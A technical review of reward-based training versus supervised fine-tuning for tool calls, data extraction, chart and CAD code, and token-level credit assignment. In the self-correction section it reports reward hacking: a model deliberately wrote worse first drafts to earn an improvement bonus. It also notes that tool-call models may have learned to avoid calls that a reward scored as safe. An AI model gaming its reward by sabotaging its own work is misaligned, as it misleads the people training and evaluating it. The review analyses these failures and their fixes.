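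The same weight reduced the share of fully correct calls from 45.4% to 25.9% under Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method. Chauhan and colleagues attribute the drop to how PPO rescales advantages across a whole batch of different prompts, which GRPO does not do.

Adding a prompt instruction to keep the user's language raised the share of fully correct calls from 32.3% to 36.1% without any training.

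### What SFT cost, and what transferred

On MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, accuracy in English fell from 70.8% to 62.2% with SFT's best checkpoint and to 70.4% with GRPO. The average over five languages fell from 67.2% to 64.7% with SFT and to 66.8% with GRPO. A developer who needs one model for many tasks may therefore prefer GRPO even if it gets fewer tool calls right.

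The evidence on unfamiliar functions and languages is less clear. On the second split, with fewer shared functions, GRPO got 42.7% of calls fully correct and SFT 26.8%. But this comparison used a fixed number of epochs, which had made SFT look much worse than it was on the first split. On Italian, Dutch and French, which were absent from the training data, SFT and GRPO wrote values in the right language almost equally often (57.9% and 57.7% on average). On Dutch, SFT did slightly worse than the untrained model and GRPO did slightly better, but this is weak support for the paper's statement that GRPO generalises better across languages.

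Several of the paper's tables also conflict. GRPO's best checkpoint gets 55.3% of calls fully correct in most of them but 66.9% in the comparison with PPO. PPO's result is 45.4% in one table and 58.4% in two others. In a table comparing model sizes, SFT beats GRPO on the second split with the 14-billion-parameter model but trails it with the smaller and larger ones. The 14-billion-parameter model's SFT score, 74.47%, is identical to GRPO's score on the other split, so it may be a copying error.

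The main conclusion holds despite these conflicts. Even if 66.9% is GRPO's true score, SFT's 67.4% still matches it. The tripled weight also hurt PPO in both tables that report its effect. But it isn't clear whether PPO or GRPO is better without that weight, or whether GRPO still does better on new functions when SFT trains for longer.

### Larger tests of tool calling

*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, a study from the company Dialpad, compares the two methods on a much larger scale. It covers six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three public datasets of tool calls (xLAM, ToolACE and Glaive). Half of its reward is for correct arguments, so unlike RM-3, it rewards correct values. The code that computes the reward also computes the final test scores, which should favour GRPO if anything.

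When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, SFT still produced the most exactly correct calls in 15 of 18 comparisons, against 2 for GRPO and 1 for SFT followed by GRPO. On xLAM, for example, SFT raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 77.8% to 89.7%, while GRPO raised it to 85.1%.

This result depends on how SFT changes the model. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the study also tried SFT on all parameters:

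| Trained and tested on | Untrained | GRPO | SFT, all parameters | SFT with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 76.6% | 83.3% | 80.4% | 88.0% |
| ToolACE | 28.1% | 25.5% | 22.8% | 30.4% |
| Glaive | 45.3% | 46.1% | 44.1% | 47.6% |

GRPO did better than full-parameter SFT but worse than SFT with LoRA in every row. Comparing GRPO only with full-parameter SFT would have suggested that rewards were better.

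GRPO did better when the test came from a different dataset than the training data. The paper reports that GRPO won 29 of 54 comparisons, with an average advantage of less than one point. But in 18 of the 54, the model was trained on a mixture of all three datasets, including the one the test came from. Without those, GRPO won 25 of 36 and SFT won 8, and GRPO's average advantage was 1.4 points.

That average includes some large failures. At three of the six model sizes, GRPO on ToolACE lowered accuracy on xLAM well below the untrained model's, for example from 76.6% to 41.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model. More than half of the ToolACE examples require no call, and the reward gives full marks for making none, so these models may have learned to call tools too rarely. In the other 33 comparisons, GRPO was ahead by almost 4 points on average. These results support Chauhan and colleagues'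 view that rewards help most with unfamiliar tools, but also show that the training data can undo the benefit.

An earlier study, *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), found a much clearer advantage for rewards. It reported a 15% gain over SFT from GRPO with a reward that scores tool names, argument names and argument values separately. The tool name is worth 1 point, the argument names together are worth 1 point, and each value is worth 1 point. The total is rescaled to run from −3 to 3. If a food order has two arguments, dish and quantity, and only the quantity is wrong, it gets 3 of 4 points, which becomes 6 × 0.75 − 3 = 1.5. Values make up half of the points when a call has two arguments and 80% when it has eight.

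Differences in the SFT data may explain some of the disagreement. Qian and colleagues criticise SFT on long reasoning written by another model, which taught their model to copy phrases like "but wait" and to use tools that didn't fit the request. The Dialpad study trained on tool calls without such reasoning. Rewards may therefore have helped partly because the model no longer had to imitate another model's reasoning, rather than because they corrected neglected values.

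*MATCH* (2026) contrasts this design with Tool-N1, which gives a single pass-or-fail score, and with Tool-Zero, which changes how strictly it scores the parts as training progresses.

*Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu et al., 2026) reports accuracy separately for tool names and arguments in a 120-billion-parameter model. The main reward is the share of the user's questions that a judge model considers resolved, and questions about the customer's own data count only if a successful tool call supports the answer. On calls that people labelled, reinforcement learning raised the share with correct arguments from 81.9% to 84.2%. On synthetic calls, that share rose only from 92.7% to 93.2%, and the share of fully correct calls did not rise.

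The first gain is small enough that it could be partly chance. The published scores are consistent with a test set of about 350 calls, which would make the gain about eight calls. Converting the finished model to a less precise number format, which is meant to save memory rather than improve accuracy, raised argument accuracy by another 0.9 points and tool-name accuracy by 1.8.

In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues found that SFT did slightly better than reinforcement learning on a mostly single-turn benchmark (0.88 against 0.86). On multi-turn tasks, SFT lowered the original model's accuracy from 54.1% to 53.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it from 54.1% to 59.5%. This fits the exposure bias explanation, since a model in a long conversation has to build on its own earlier calls. However, the original model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and Chen and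 colleagues caution that the result might differ for one that had not.

### Format or values?

In data extraction, a model reads a document or image and fills in a record. A schema specifies which fields the record must have and the type of data in each. A record can follow the schema and still contain the wrong invoice total. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), benchmarks for structured output test whether records follow the schema but not whether the extracted values are correct.

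Three studies measure both and train with rewards. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model at Apple to extract records from photographs, screenshots, documents and charts. *RL-Struct* (Hu and Wu, 2025) trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write recipes as JSON. *Extract-0* (Godoy, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to extract facts from scientific, medical and encyclopedic texts.

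The table shows how format and values changed with rewards, and includes two of the tool-call studies for comparison. The rows for Hu and Wu compare a model trained with rewards to one trained with SFT. The other rows compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

| Study | Format or structure | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and colleagues, fixed epochs | Right tool and argument names: 91.5% → 91.9% | All values correct: 32.3% → 51.5% |
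| Chen and colleagues, calls labelled by people | Right tool: 94.0% → 94.8% | Arguments correct: 81.9% → 84.2% |
| Feng and colleagues, without SFT | Follows schema: 58.7% → 72.0% | Fields correct: 45.6% → 47.1% |
| Feng and colleagues, after SFT | Follows schema: 85.8% → 86.6% | Fields correct: 56.5% → 56.9% |
| Hu and Wu | Correct structure: 65.4% → 89.7% | Content score: 80.0 → 84.5 |
| Godoy, after SFT | Valid JSON: 79.9% → 89.0% | Similarity per valid record: 0.63 → 0.64 |

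In the three extraction studies, rewards improved the format more than the values. In the tool-call studies, the format was already close to perfect, so most of the reward left to gain was for correct values. A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning fixes the easiest errors first, and a missing bracket is usually easier to fix than a misread number.

Feng and colleagues give the clearest example, because they based their reward on the fields. It is

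R = α · (share of fields correct)²

where α is 1 if the record follows the schema and 0.8 if it doesn't. Output that isn't valid JSON gets −0.1. Numbers that the image doesn't state explicitly count as correct within 5%.

If a record breaks the schema and has 45.6% of its fields correct, its reward is 0.8 × 0.456² = 0.166. Repairing the schema alone raises the reward to 0.208, as much as getting 51% of the fields correct without repairing it. Squaring the share of correct fields also reduces the reward for progress on hard images. For a record that follows the schema, going from 20% to 30% of fields correct adds 0.05 to the reward, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17.

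SFT did much better with the same 14,000 examples. It raised the share of records that follow the schema to 81.3% and the share of correct fields to 54.9%, a gain of 9.3 points compared with 1.5 from rewards. Feng and colleagues suspect that a small model learns less from its own attempts than from answers by stronger models. The model makes 32 attempts at each image, but if it misreads a blurry price every time, no attempt earns a reward for the correct price, whereas a reference answer contains it.

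Some of SFT's gain in correct fields may also come from better structure. A value in the wrong place in the record doesn't count as correct, and a group of fields gets credit only if every field in it is right. The SFT examples came from much the same pipeline as the test records, so the model could learn that pipeline's conventions, such as how to group the information on a menu.

Hu and Wu's reward mostly measured format. Valid JSON and the required field names were worth 1 point each, standard formatting up to 0.4, and content up to 0.5. The share of records with the right structure rose by 24 percentage points, and the content score rose by 4.5 points. This score combines word overlap with an overall rating from GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether the model got each quantity in a recipe right.

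They removed the three format rewards one at a time but never the content reward, so the source of the 4.5 points is unclear. Without the reward for required field names, correct structure fell to 45.6%, but the content score was 85.0, slightly higher than with the full reward. In a sample of failures, the reward-trained model mostly wrote valid JSON with wrong values, while 65% of the SFT model's failures were invented field names or unclosed brackets.

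Their diagnosis reverses the argument from boilerplate. They think SFT learns content well enough, but that cross-entropy may give too little weight to small syntax errors. One missing bracket among hundreds of tokens hardly changes the average loss, yet it makes the whole record unreadable. Their SFT model is a weak basis for a general conclusion, though. Only 72.1% of its records were valid JSON, compared with 82.1% for GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, which suggests a better SFT run could have closed much of the gap.

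Godoy's reward is the average similarity between each extracted field and the reference, and it works differently for each type of data:

- For numbers, similarity depends on the relative difference, and for dates on how far apart they are.
- For text, another model converts both versions into vectors that represent their meaning, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors.
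- For lists, an algorithm pairs the items. The score is twice the total similarity of the pairs, divided by the combined length of both lists. If the reference has three names and the model finds two of them, the score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8.

A record that isn't valid JSON, or that lacks a required field, gets 0. After SFT on about 280,000 synthetic examples, the model averaged 0.507 on 1,000 test tasks, and GRPO raised this to 0.573. But the share of valid records also rose, and dividing the average score by that share gives a similarity per valid record of 0.635 after SFT and 0.644 after GRPO. By this estimate, nearly nine tenths of the gain came from more valid records, though as with the charts, the estimate may understate how much the values improved. SFT had improved both measures more clearly, raising the share of valid records from 42.7% to 79.9% and the similarity per valid record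 from 0.54 to 0.635.

A reward based on similarity of meaning suits descriptions, which can be correct in many wordings. It is riskier for product codes and names, because two codes that differ in one character may have very similar vectors. The model would then get nearly full reward for a wrong code.

Developers can also get the format right without rewards by using constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema. In Hu and Wu's test, this made every record valid JSON but left the content score at 79.5, about the same as after SFT. It was also six times slower. Feng and colleagues found that OpenAI's structured output mode raised the share of GPT-4o's records that followed the schema from 92.4% to 99.7%, but the share of correct fields fell from 63.0% to 60.5%.

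## How does one score reach the few tokens that earned it?

Like SFT, standard GRPO weights every token in an output equally, because all of them share one advantage. Even with a reward based on hole diameters, the correction therefore applies to every token in the program. The model learns which token mattered only from differences between its outputs, so this learning depends heavily on what else differs between them and how often the right value appears.

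### Four versions of one program

Suppose a user asks for a block with a 22 mm hole, and the model writes four programs that are identical except for the diameter. Two set it to 22 mm and score 1, and two set it to 21 mm and score 0. The four programs' advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1.

If the model gives token k a probability of pₖ at some position, the average push on that token's logit over G samples is

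(1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ · (xᵢ − pₖ)

where xᵢ is 1 if sample i has token k there and 0 if it has another token. Each term is the SFT push multiplied by the sample's advantage.

All four programs share the same tokens up to the diameter. For each of these tokens, xᵢ is always 1, so the push is (1 + 1 − 1 − 1) × (1 − p) / 4 = 0. Suppose the model gives 22 and 21 a probability of 0.5 each at the diameter. The two correct programs each contribute 1 × 0.5 to the push on 22, and the two wrong ones each contribute −1 × −0.5, so the average is 0.5. The push on 21 is −0.5. Only the probabilities of the diameter's value change, even though every token within a program got the same advantage.

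The updates for the closing bracket cancel less exactly, because it follows 22 in two programs and 21 in the others. This hardly matters if the model already predicts the bracket with probability 0.99. Some versions of GRPO also average over the tokens in each output, which makes the cancellation slightly less exact when the programs differ in length.

Differences in style are a bigger problem. Suppose the model names the finished block `result` or `part` with equal probability. The name has no effect on the score, but in a group of two correct and two wrong programs, it often lines up with the score by chance. In one group in eight, both correct programs use one name and both wrong programs use the other, so GRPO reinforces the name as strongly as the diameter. In half of the groups it reinforces the name half as strongly, and in the rest not at all.

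A program contains many such choices. With ten independent ones, their combined push in a single group is typically about 0.79 (the square root of the summed squares), compared with 0.5 for the diameter. Averaged over 64 groups, the stylistic push shrinks to about 0.10, while the push on the diameter stays at 0.5. GRPO can therefore find the value without any special weights, but it needs many samples.

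### Values that never turn up

If the model gives the correct diameter a probability of only 0.01, the chance that it appears at least once in a group of eight is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. In the other 92%, every program is wrong, so the model learns nothing from an all-or-nothing score. A reward with partial credit may give the eight programs different scores, but only for their other parts, so the model still can't learn the correct diameter from it.

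The table extends the calculation to other probabilities, assuming the score depends only on the value. When a share m of a group is correct, the push on the correct value is √(m(1 − m)). The third column averages this push over all possible groups of eight.

| Probability of the correct value | Groups with both right and wrong values | Average push, GRPO | Push, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.003 | 0.999 |
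| 0.01 | 8% | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 8% | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Developers use different learning rates for the two methods, so the columns show where each method pushes hardest, not which one learns faster. SFT pushes hardest on values the model almost never writes, while GRPO pushes hardest on values the model gets right about half the time, and its push weakens less as the model improves. This may partly explain why rewards worked best after SFT on charts and CAD programs.

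Groups with no variation in score also become common once training succeeds. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to call tools and found that the correctness score varied within 61% of groups during the first ten steps, but later within only about 10%.

### Code that never ran

*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to direct credit in code, also eased the sampling problem. It used PPO to train a 6.7-billion-parameter model on programming problems with unit tests. The reward was 1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for a crash and −1 for code that didn't compile.

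At first they gave the model most of a correct solution and asked only for the ending, so that it had few decisions to get right. As its success rate rose, they gave it less of the solution, until it wrote the whole program. They also excluded any code that the tests had not executed from the update. In one of their examples, a test input runs only 75% of a solution, so the other 25% can't have affected the score.

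| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 29.8% |
| Plain PPO | 31.7% |
| PPO, ignoring code that never ran | 34.6% |
| PPO, starting near the end | 35.5% |
| Both changes | 36.1% |

Ignoring unexecuted code added 2.9 points to plain PPO but only 0.6 points, or about 11 problems, once the model started near the end. The method would also help little with charts and CAD. A plotting script usually runs from top to bottom, so there is no unexecuted code to ignore, and the lines that run contain boilerplate as well as values.

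### Weights for the parts of a tool call

Tool calls have parts that a program can easily identify. *ResT* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) divides each output into format tags, tool names, parameters and reasoning, and multiplies the GRPO update by a different weight for each part. The starting weights are inversely related to each part's average entropy, so the most predictable parts get the most weight at first. During training, the weight on format falls and the weights on parameters and reasoning rise.

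They justify the starting weights by their effect on noise. When the model samples a token, the expected squared length of the gradient on its logits is

1 − Σₖ pₖ²

This value is 0.5 when two tokens are equally likely and about 0.02 when their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Giving predictable tokens more weight therefore makes the updates steadier. But low noise doesn't guarantee a useful signal, since a token that never varies adds no noise and no signal. Unequal weights also generally change the update's average direction, although Lin and colleagues describe the reweighted update as unbiased.

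The table shows accuracy on the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. It includes a version of SFT with extra weight on the tool calls, one of the few direct tests of such weighting.

| Qwen3 model | Untrained | SFT | SFT, extra weight on tool calls | GRPO | ResT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 8.6% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 16.0% |
| 4B | 48.0% | 43.0% | 48.3% | 41.6% | 50.4% |
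| 8B | 33.0% | 28.8% | 29.0% | 36.0% | 40.1% |
| 14B | 36.6% | 28.1% | 27.6% | 38.9% | 44.3% |

ResT beat GRPO at every model size. Its headline gain of 8.8 points over GRPO comes from the 4-billion-parameter model, which GRPO training had made worse. ResT improved that model by 2.4 points over its score before training.

Extra weight in SFT clearly helped only that same model, and it did little more than undo the damage from ordinary SFT. On a second benchmark, API-Bank, it again helped the 4-billion-parameter model but lowered the accuracy of the other three by 0.8 to 4.2 points. These results are fairly direct evidence against weighting whole tool calls more heavily, although the experiments didn't test extra weight on the values alone.

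Another comparison suggests that these results are noisy. ResT multiplies all rewards by a factor that shrinks during training. Every output in a group gets the same factor, so it should almost cancel when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Yet removing it lowered accuracy on API-Bank by 0.8, 4.5 and 6.5 points with three models. Either the code differs from the published formula, or results vary between runs by as much as many of the reported gains. Chauhan and colleagues tripled the weight on argument values and gained only about one test turn with GRPO, which is another reason to expect modest benefits from such weights.

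### Replaying an output with the answer in view

Weights for whole parts of an output can't tell a correct argument from a wrong one beside it. Zhai and colleagues try to locate the error itself. Their method, MRTPO, uses the information that each reward already relies on, such as the required format, an error message from the database or the correct query. For each reward it works as follows:

1. The model writes its output as usual, without seeing any of this information.
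2. The software feeds the finished output back through the model twice, once with the information for every reward in the prompt and once with this reward's information left out.
3. At each token it measures how much the model's predictions differ between the two passes, as a distance q between 0 and 1.
4. It multiplies the reward's advantage at that token by 0.5 + 0.5 · q / q̄, where q̄ is the average distance over the output.

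A token with five times the average distance gets a weight of 3, and a token with zero distance gets 0.5. The weights average 1, so they redistribute credit among tokens without changing the total.

In one example, the model writes a database query that reads from a nonexistent table, `telefone`, instead of the correct one, `phone`. The model's predictions change most at `telefone` and at the selected columns, so most of the penalty falls on those tokens. The credit for correct formatting goes mainly to the format tags.

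MRTPO was more accurate than GDPO, a variant of GRPO that computes a separate advantage for each reward and adds them up, but still spreads the total evenly over the output. On six sets of database questions, average accuracy rose from 67.3% with GDPO to 68.6% with MRTPO for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 71.6% to 73.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Shuffling the token weights within each output lowered the larger model's accuracy to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO. The gain therefore seems to depend on which tokens get more weight, not merely on weighting them unequally.

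On tool calls, MRTPO's final gain over GDPO was smaller, between 0.1 and 1.6 points. MRTPO made the greatest difference to the format. After ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the required format in 97% of cases, compared with 2% for GDPO and 4% for GRPO. The reward for correct names and values rose early with all three methods. So better credit assignment sped up learning of the format much more than it improved the arguments.

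Most of the weight for a correct call went to the reasoning in which the model chose the call. Function names and JSON syntax, which right and wrong calls share, got about a fifth of the weight an even split would give them. If the model makes its mistake while reasoning, extra weight on the argument doesn't address the cause, because the argument comes later in the output.

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) found that a similar replay was poor at distinguishing good steps from bad ones in maths. The researchers took 400 solutions and measured how each token's probability changed when the prompt described the solution as correct and brilliant, and when it described it as wrong and terrible. If these changes identified good and bad steps, the two prompts should shift a token's probability in opposite directions. Among tokens whose probability changed noticeably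 under both prompts, 91% to 96% shifted in the same direction. The largest changes were at words like "Wait" and "Therefore", while the probabilities of digits and operators hardly changed.

They therefore did the opposite of MRTPO and reduced the weight of the most affected tokens by up to 20%. Compared with GRPO, this raised average accuracy on five maths competitions from 49.0% to 53.7% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 71.2% to 73.3% with a 4-billion-parameter model. Raising the weight of those tokens by up to 20% also improved on GRPO, but by less, so some of the benefit may have little to do with which tokens get more credit. Training collapsed when the maximum reduction was 50% or more.

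The type of information probably explains part of the conflict. A verdict of "wrong" doesn't identify the faulty number in a long solution, but a reference query includes the right table name. He and colleagues also tried correct and incorrect reference solutions and reached the same conclusion, so the type of information can't be the whole explanation. Their solutions were about 10,000 tokens long, leaving far more room for changes in wording than a short query. For a tool call or a CAD program with a known diameter, Zhai and colleagues' results are more relevant, and their shuffling test is good evidence that the replay found a real signal.

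### Credit from a second model

A separate model can also judge which tokens deserve credit. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They estimate how much a step's score would change if a meaningless padding token replaced one of its tokens. Testing every token separately would be slow, so they approximate the change as

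Iᵢ ≈ ∇R · (eᵢ − e₀)

where eᵢ is the vector that represents token i inside the reward model, e₀ is the vector for the padding token and ∇R is the gradient of the score with respect to eᵢ. One forward and one backward pass give the result for all tokens in a step. Each token then gets the reward

R · (1 + 0.5 · wᵢ)

where R is the step's score and wᵢ is the token's share of the total influence in that step, ignoring signs. If a step scores 0.8 and one token has half of the influence, that token gets 1.0 and a token with no influence gets 0.8. The method, called P2T, adds this reward to the usual GRPO advantage.

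On seven maths tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.0% with GRPO, 50.6% when every token also got its step's score, and 53.8% with P2T. Wu and colleagues conclude that 3.2 of the 5.8 points gained over GRPO came from dividing credit within steps. That effect is surprisingly large, because a token's average share of the credit in a 100-token step is 1%, so P2T changes the average token's reward by only 0.5%.

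Another model, trained on a mixture of maths and code, scored 32.3% with P2T and 28.6% with GRPO on problems from the Codeforces programming contests. On the CodeContests benchmark, it scored 35.8% with P2T and 28.1% with GRPO. That makes P2T more promising for code than methods tested only on maths, but its results depend on the reward model. Its average on the maths tests ranged from 50.0% to 53.8% across three reward models. A reward model that can't detect a wrong hole diameter won't direct any credit to it.

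P2T can also penalise the wrong token because it ignores the sign of the influence. A correct number that raised the score of an otherwise faulty step can get the largest penalty in that step. A version that used the sign did worse, at 52.6%. Wu and colleagues suspect that its positive and negative terms were out of balance.

In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) assign rewards to tokens more directly. A teacher model reads each program and marks the tokens that make it secure, and each marked token earns a fixed bonus. They divide the penalty for a security flaw evenly among all the program's tokens. They train with PPO, which uses a second network to estimate how much reward will follow each token, so tokens in one output can have different advantages.

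With these rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote code that was both correct and secure in 38.5% of tasks on the C and C++ part of CWEval, a security benchmark, compared with 30.8% without them. The percentages are consistent with a test of 52 tasks, in which case the gap is four tasks, but scores on two larger security benchmarks also improved, by 4.8 and 8.0 points.

This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rewarding individual tokens, because removing the token rewards also removed the teacher's judgement of security and left only a general reward model. A fairer test would give the teacher's total score to the whole program and measure how much of the gain remains.

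### Uncertain tokens or predictable ones?

Several methods choose tokens by how unsure the model is. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks at lines of code that depend on other files in a project. In one example, all the model's attempts correctly begin with `ListCellViewAdapter`, and whether the line is right depends only on the type that follows, which is `ProgramData` in some attempts and `MySchedule` in others.

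GRPO often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Dai and colleagues remove it for tokens that have a below-average log-probability and appear in an attempt with an above-average score. This lets an unlikely but successful identifier gain probability more freely. The rule can also remove the penalty for an unlikely variable name that happened to be in a good attempt.

Removing this step lowered exact matches in Python from 35.9% to 34.5%, a loss of about 44 of 3,000 completions. Plain GRPO scored 35.1%, higher than the method without this step, so in Python the step may only make up for losses from other parts of the method. In Java, the full method beat plain GRPO by a wider margin, 42.5% to 37.5%.

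In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) go further and update only the most uncertain tokens. They measured entropy in more than a million tokens of mathematical reasoning. Over half had an entropy below 0.01. The top 20% were above 0.672, close to the 0.693 of an even choice between two tokens. The most uncertain tokens were typically words such as "however" and "suppose", which set the direction of the argument. Word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas were among the most predictable.

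The experiments used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that also discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Updating only the top 20% of tokens raised average accuracy on six maths tests from 66.6% to 70.7% with a 32-billion-parameter model and from 61.4% to 64.4% with a 14-billion-parameter one, but made almost no difference with an 8-billion-parameter one. Updating only the other 80% did much worse than updating all tokens.

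Wang and colleagues' method and ResT agree more than their descriptions suggest, although ResT gives predictable tool names and parameters the most weight at first. ResT averages entropy over a whole part of the output, so a part can have low average entropy even if it contains an uncertain value. If nine argument tokens have an entropy of 0.01 and one has 0.69, the average is only 0.08. ResT then raises the weight of all ten, including the uncertain value, which Wang and colleagues' method would also update.

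The two approaches do differ on reasoning tokens, which ResT gives less weight early in training. Still, removing all updates on those tokens lowered ResT's accuracy on API-Bank by 2.0 to 4.4 points. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that reasoning tokens matter, but removing the scaling factor that should cancel out lowered accuracy by at least as much.

The two methods also differ when the model is confident and wrong. Suppose it gives 21 a probability of 0.99 and the correct 22 only 0.01. The entropy is 0.056, far below the threshold Wang and colleagues found. In the 8% of groups where 22 does appear, their rule would probably discard the update on that token, while ResT would strengthen it. ResT's choice therefore looks safer for rare values, but in the other 92% of groups neither method has an example of 22 to reinforce.

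It is too early to recommend either method for chart or CAD programs, since neither study trained on them. For CAD, *Ortho2CAD* argues for updating at the level of the whole sequence, where its overlap score applies, rather than assigning finer credit.

### Which predictions does reinforcement learning change?

Wang and colleagues also measured how training changed the model's uncertainty. They had the trained 14-billion-parameter model write solutions, ran the same text through the original model, and marked the 20% of positions where each model was most uncertain. After 1,360 training steps, the two sets of positions still overlapped by 86.7%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Entropy changed most, and mostly upwards, where the original model had been unsure, and hardly changed where it had been confident.

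This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly adjusts decisions where the model already gave more than one option substantial probability. If so, it would help a model that splits its probability between 21 and 22 much more than one that puts nearly all of it on 21, which agrees with the sampling calculation.

Entropy doesn't measure how many answers changed, though. If a model raises the probability of the correct diameter from 0.4 to 0.6 and there is only one alternative, its preferred answer switches from wrong to right but its entropy stays the same. Rising entropy is also less desirable for a dimension than for a line of reasoning, because the user wants one number. In Lin and colleagues' tool-call training, average entropy settled at about 0.04 with GRPO and 0.02 with ResT.

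To measure this directly, one could run the same reference programs through a model before and after training and count how often its most probable token changes, separately for values and boilerplate. If rewards correct neglected values, the changes should be concentrated on values, and most should be from wrong to right.

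## Which rewards fail, and why?

Rewards tend to improve what they measure and little else. *MM-ReCoder*, which presents a chart-to-code model from Brown University and Amazon, shows this by testing two rewards in different proportions.

The rule-based reward compares the chart type, layout, text and colours of the generated chart with those of the reference, and averages the four scores. It doesn't check where the text ends up, so a chart with overlapping labels can earn full marks. It doesn't check data values either. The model-based reward, like Ma and colleagues' visual reward, uses a large vision model to compare the two charts, so it can penalise overlapping labels.

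The table shows the results on ChartMimic. In every run, a reward for the right output format had the remaining weight of 0.1.

| Rule-based weight | Model-based weight | Programs that run | Low-level score | High-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 95.0% | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 95.0% | 84.3 | 83.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 94.3% | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 95.5% | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 93.3% | 83.9 | 83.8 |
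| 0 | 0.9 | 95.5% | 78.2 | 83.8 |

Removing the model-based reward lowered the high-level score by about 5 points, and removing the rule-based reward lowered the low-level score by almost 6. The share of working programs hardly changed, so the drops must have come from differences in the charts themselves. But as in the earlier chart studies, the scores measure much the same things as the rewards, so some of this agreement comes from that overlap.

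Between those extremes, the weights made almost no difference, perhaps because of how GRPO computes advantages. If all eight charts in a group get the same rule-based score and differ only in their model-based scores, raising the model-based weight from 0.1 to 0.7 doesn't change the advantages. The factor of seven cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. So once a model has mastered one part of the reward, even a small weight on another part can produce full-sized updates.

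Including data values in the reward at all is probably more important than their exact weight. Ma and colleagues gave them 0.4 of their text reward, but a weight of 0.1 would produce the same advantages in any group of scripts that differed only in their data. The weight matters more while the scripts still differ in other parts, such as titles or layout, because those differences can outweigh a small reward for values. *MM-ReCoder* varied the balance between two broad rewards, not the weight on data values, so it doesn't test this directly.

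### A bonus for self-correction

*MM-ReCoder* was also trained to write a script and then revise it using the resulting chart or error message. When only the second version earned a reward, the model repeated its first script 47% of the time. A bonus of 0.1 for any improvement was meant to encourage real revisions.

The bonus for improving on the first draft failed because it was easier to get by making the first draft worse than by making the second one better. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model whose final chart scores 0.84 receives a reward of 0.84 if its first draft was just as good, but 0.94 if the first draft was worse. With the bonus, first drafts became much worse, with a low-level score of 66.7 instead of 81.8, and only 64.5% of them ran. Second drafts scored 84.3, about the same as without the bonus (83.9).

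Adding half of the first draft's score to the reward penalized bad first drafts. First-draft scores recovered to 85.0, but the model then improved only 2.2% of charts and repeated its code in 56% of cases. Two-stage training worked better. In the first stage, all eight attempts revised the same first draft, and the model was trained only on the revisions, so it could not gain reward by writing a worse first draft. The second stage trained the model on both drafts but rewarded only the final chart. Scores then rose from 83.7 on the first draft to 86.0 on the second.

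A reward for correcting values could fail in the same way. If a model that generates CAD parts were rewarded for every dimension it fixed, it could write wrong dimensions and then fix them. Rewarding the accuracy of the final part avoids this.

### Five rewards for code

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared five rewards on 1,438 hard Python problems:

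- Format: the output contains code that a program can extract.
- Syntax: the code parses.
- Similarity: the code resembles a reference solution in its tokens and structure.
- Static checking: Pylint, a tool that inspects code without running it, rates the code for faults such as undefined names and for style.
- Execution: the code passes a share of the tests.

They trained two autoregressive models, which generate output from left to right, and two diffusion models, which start with a masked output and fill it in over many rounds. The table shows how much each model's average score on five benchmarks changed after training, in percentage points.

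| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder (autoregressive) | Seed-Coder (autoregressive) | DiffuCoder (diffusion) | Dream-Coder (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | −0.7 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Syntax | +0.3 | −0.2 | −8.8 | −0.2 |
| Similarity | −1.3 | +0.4 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Static checking | −1.1 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| Execution | +1.5 | +0.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 |

The format reward slightly lowered the scores of all four models. They could presumably write extractable code already, which left little room for improvement. The similarity reward lowered the average for three models, which fits the earlier point that different programs can be equally correct. The execution and static checking rewards each helped three of the four.

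Static checking works as a reward even though Pylint doesn't check whether a program solves the problem, which complicates the principle that rewards improve only what they measure. Pylint's rating may be a useful proxy because undefined names and unreachable code cause failures. It would be a poor proxy for correct values, since a CAD program with a 21 mm hole gets the same rating as one with a 22 mm hole.

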